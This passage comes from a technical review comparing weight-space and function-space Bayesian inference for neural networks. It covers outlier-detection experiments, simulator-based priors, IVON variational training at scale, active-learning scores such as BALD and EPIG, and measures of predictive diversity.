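| Regularized divergence | Random | 91.0% | 0.020 | 85.3% |
| Regularized divergence | KMNIST | 90.9% | 0.042 | 99.7% |
| Functional variational networks | Random | 91.0% | 0.027 | 92.5% |
| Functional variational networks | KMNIST | 90.6% | 0.024 | 97.5% |
| Linearized inference on functions | Random | 90.9% | 0.022 | 80.2% |
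| Linearized inference on functions | KMNIST | 90.7% | 0.021 | 77.9% |
| Mean-field inference on weights | None | 91.3% | 0.010 | 80.5% |

With KMNIST, the regularized method detected nearly all the outliers, but its calibration error doubled. Mean-field inference on weights had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods in the table. The linearized method did not benefit from KMNIST. Its prior came from a distribution over weights and may not have varied much on those images. If so, choosing them as inputs could not create much disagreement there.

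The 99.7% figure may not hold for other outliers. Handwritten digits, a common choice of outliers for Fashion-MNIST, look much more like KMNIST characters than like clothes. This is a milder form of the problem in the hypernetwork study, where the test inputs came from ν itself.

Borrowed data can also be too similar to the training data. On handwritten digit classification, switching from random images to KMNIST lowered the accuracy of functional variational networks from 97.6% to 94.3% and did not improve outlier detection. The divergence probably pulled predictions towards the prior on images that were close to real digits.

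### Knowledge that is easier to state about functions

The best reason to work with functions is that they make prior knowledge easier to express. An engineer may know that a pendulum weighs between 0.9 and 1.1 kilograms and approximately obeys Newton's laws, but can't easily translate this into a distribution over a network's 501 weights.

Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, use a simulator directly. A draw from their prior is

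$$h(x)=g(x,\phi)+\tilde h(x),$$

where $g$ is a simple simulator, $\phi$ holds physical constants drawn from plausible ranges, and $\tilde h$ is a smooth Gaussian process for effects that the simulator leaves out, such as friction. At each step, their method, SIMPEL, samples some inputs, runs the simulator there many times with different constants, and fits a Gaussian to the outputs. An ensemble of networks then moves towards functions that fit both the data and this Gaussian, while a repulsive force on outputs keeps the networks apart.

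In tests on a pendulum, gene expression in single cells, a greenhouse and a racing car, SIMPEL predicted well from little data and matched the best alternatives when data were plentiful. On the pendulum, leaving out the Gaussian process made predictions worse with large datasets, because the simulator alone omits some of the physics.

In another experiment, a radio-controlled car had to learn to reverse into a parking space by drifting. SIMPEL needed about half as many trial runs as the same kind of ensemble without the simulator. By the tenth run, the car parked almost perfectly with SIMPEL but still drove away from the target with the other method. Both methods worked in function space, so this result shows the value of the simulator rather than of the choice of space. But the simulator would have been hard to use as a prior on weights.

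A good prior can make the network unnecessary. Cinquin and Bamler predicted ocean currents in the Gulf of Mexico from 20 velocity measurements, using a Gaussian process prior built from the physics of fluids. The Gaussian process alone had the highest test log likelihood, −0.5, compared with −6.6 for their function-space network and −22.7 for the linearized method with a prior on weights.

Someone with a prior on functions can still run inference on weights. Agata and Okazaki (2026), in *Functional-prior-based approaches to Bayesian PDE-constrained inversion using physics-informed neural networks*, first adjust the mean and width of each weight's prior until the network's random functions resemble draws from a chosen Gaussian process, then run an ordinary sampler on the weights. They compared this with a particle method that works directly on outputs, using both to infer the speed of seismic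 waves underground and the permeability of a porous material. Both approaches estimated the posterior accurately, though the particle method was more accurate. Fitting the weight prior was more flexible because it works with existing samplers.

Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, also train the network's activation functions. They report that one wide hidden layer with flexible activations can match the desired prior on functions.

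### The case for staying with weights

For large networks, the strongest evidence favours working in weight space. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-2 language model with 773 million parameters from scratch, using an independent Gaussian for each weight. Their optimizer, IVON, reached a validation perplexity of 12.6, against 13.0 for the standard optimizer, AdamW, and used nearly the same computing resources. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better.

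IVON draws a set of weights at each step, computes the gradient there, and uses it to estimate the curvature $h$ of the loss for each weight. The standard deviation of that weight is then

$$\sigma=\frac1{\sqrt{\lambda(h+\delta)}},$$

where $\lambda$ is usually the number of training examples and $\delta$ is the weight decay. A weight with no effect on the loss has $h=0$. With a million examples and a weight decay of 0.0001, its standard deviation would be 0.1. Users choose the weight decay much as they would for an ordinary optimizer, so much of this distribution's entropy may reflect a training setting. IVON's predictions can still be good, as this comparison on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs, shows:

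| How the ResNet-50 network was trained and used | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 0.066 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 76.6% | 0.038 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 77.3% | 0.035 |
| IVON, average of 64 sampled networks | 77.5% | 0.022 |

The mean weights alone accounted for most of the gain in accuracy, while sampling mainly improved calibration. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 with IVON also detected house numbers better than those trained with ordinary gradient descent, with an AUROC of 0.892 compared with 0.867.

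An earlier version of IVON won both tracks of a 2021 competition that scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior, which had been computed on hundreds of specialized processors. The winning entry combined five separately trained Gaussians. A method can therefore approximate the distribution of predictions well even if it works entirely on weights. This is consistent with the collapse that Coker and colleagues proved, because their result concerns the best mean-field fit as the width goes to infinity.

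Function-space methods have not yet shown comparable results at this scale, partly because they need so much memory. For a network with 773 million weights, the derivatives of a single output take about 3 gigabytes to store. A full linearized covariance at 100 inputs would need 100 such sets for every output. The last-layer shortcut of Rudner and colleagues avoids most of this memory use but makes the approximation rougher.

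Shen and colleagues did not compare IVON with inference on functions, and they found that IVON works poorly with batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training. Other variational methods on weights can perform worse than simple ensembles. Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, trained small networks to predict the energies of titanium dioxide structures and organic molecules. Ensembles did better on most measures of accuracy and uncertainty, although the variational networks were competitive or better on calibration error and on the energies of the molecules.

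### Why the single most likely function is a poor target

Some people want only one network. Ordinary training with weight decay finds the weights with the highest posterior density, and these do not generally give the function with the highest posterior density. Qiu and colleagues derive an objective for the most likely function:

$$\ln p(\mathcal D\mid f_\theta)+\ln p(\theta)-\tfrac12\ln\det\mathbb E_{x\sim\nu}\bigl[J(x)^\top J(x)\bigr].$$

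The last term corrects for how the map from weights to functions stretches volume. Maximizing the objective gives the same function however one parameterizes the model. In the wave model, it also gave lower test error than ordinary training and fitted less of the noise.

In neural networks, the determinant can be zero, which makes the objective infinite. For example, if a network has one hidden unit and computes $v\tanh(wx)$, changing $w$ has no effect at $v=0$, so one column of $J$ is zero. The function that is zero everywhere then counts as infinitely likely, whatever the data. Qiu and colleagues prove that the determinant is also zero wherever a symmetry leaves the weights unchanged. Nearly all networks have such points, for instance where two hidden units have identical weights, so that swapping them changes nothing.

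Adding a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix removes the infinities. For large networks, Qiu and colleagues approximate the result by penalizing how much the outputs change when the weights receive a little random noise. This gave lower error than ordinary training on seven of eight UCI data sets, but about the same accuracy on images. When they fine-tuned a pretrained network on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 96.4%, compared with 96.3% for ordinary training, and calibration error was 2.1%, compared with 2.6%. They question whether dependence on the parameterization matters much in practice, since people developed today's training methods for the standard parameterizations and do not change the parameterization during training.

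This is an argument against picking one function by its density, but not against averaging over a distribution of functions, because a point with infinite density can still have negligible probability.

### Information about parameters and about predictions

In active learning, a program chooses which unlabelled inputs a person should label next. A popular score called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) measures how much the label would reduce the entropy of the parameters, on average over the possible labels:

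$$\mathrm{BALD}(x)=\mathbb E_{p(y\mid x)}\bigl[H[p(\theta)]-H[p(\theta\mid x,y)]\bigr].$$

Here $p(\theta)$ is the distribution after the labels seen so far. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, instead measure how much the label would reduce uncertainty about the label $y_*$ of a random input $x_*$ from the distribution $p_*$ that matters to the user:

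$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x)=\mathbb E_{p_*(x_*)\,p(y\mid x)}\bigl[H[p(y_*\mid x_*)]-H[p(y_*\mid x_*,x,y)]\bigr].$$

The name stands for expected predictive information gain. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to David MacKay's work in 1992. For the exact posterior of the two-weight example, the scores in nats are:

| Input to label | BALD | EPIG if only (1, 1) matters | EPIG if only (1, −1) matters |
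|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0.347 | 0 | 0.144 |

BALD always prefers (1, −1), even when the two sensors will always agree and the label would be useless. Bickford Smith and colleagues give an extreme example in which the user needs to know a smooth random function only between 0 and 1. Measuring the function at more and more points, further and further from that interval, gives unlimited information about the function as a whole but almost none about its values in the interval.

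BALD equals the mutual information used to measure a classifier's epistemic uncertainty at $x$. It depends on the weights only through the predictions at $x$, so rescaling ReLU units cannot inflate it as it can parameter entropy. But BALD does not include an input distribution, so disagreement at an irrelevant input counts as much as disagreement at an important one.

On a synthetic task with 100,000 unlabelled inputs, BALD chose such unusual ones that it did worse than random selection. In another test, the model had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the unlabelled images included all ten digits. EPIG had a large advantage there and a smaller one on cleaner data. It still did well when Bickford Smith and colleagues knew nothing about the target inputs and drew $x_*$ from the unlabelled pool, so a rough guess at the input distribution can be much better than none.

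EPIG takes more computation for classifiers, roughly in proportion to the number of target inputs. For Gaussian processes it simplifies, because the remaining variance does not depend on the label's value. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) uses this version.

### Matching the space to the task

The right choice also depends on which summary of the posterior the user needs. Plummer (2026), in *Functional Bias and Tangent-Space Geometry in Variational Inference*, shows that a mean-field approximation close to the posterior has only a second-order error for sums of terms that each involve one weight, but a larger, first-order error for products of different weights. The average prediction of a linear model is such a sum, but the variance of the prediction at $x=(x_1,x_2)$ includes the term $2x_1x_2\operatorname{Cov}(w_1,w_2)$. Mean-field inference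 may therefore give good average predictions but poor estimates of disagreement. When the approximation is far from the posterior, even the sums can be badly wrong. In the two-weight example, each weight has a variance of 0.505 under the exact posterior and 0.020 under the mean-field fit.

Inference over weights is the sensible starting point for a large network whose users mainly want accurate, calibrated predictions on familiar inputs. Inference over functions is more attractive when data are scarce, the inputs have few dimensions, and someone can state a credible prior and say which inputs the model will be used on. Without such a prior, the extra work is harder to justify. A small deep ensemble is a useful baseline in either case.

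### What to measure instead of parameter entropy

A direct measure of predictive diversity in regression is the average variance of the predictions under a stated input distribution:

$$D_\nu=\mathbb E_{x\sim\nu}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_{\theta\sim q}f_\theta(x)\bigr].$$

This is half the average squared distance between two independently sampled predictors. For classifiers, the corresponding measure is the average mutual information between label and weights. Neither measure requires a density over weights, so both also work for hypernetworks and ensembles.

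They are also much easier to estimate than entropy in hundreds of dimensions. If the predictions at an input are roughly Gaussian, the standard error of their estimated variance is about 20% with 50 sampled networks and about 70% with five. Averaging over more inputs reduces the error only partly, because the same networks make all the predictions.

A single average can hide important differences, so it is better to report disagreement separately for ordinary test data and each kind of unfamiliar input. At least one unfamiliar set should be kept out of training and tuning. Where labels exist, accuracy and calibration should be reported too. In the Fashion-MNIST comparison, only the calibration error showed that the regularized method did worse after switching to KMNIST.
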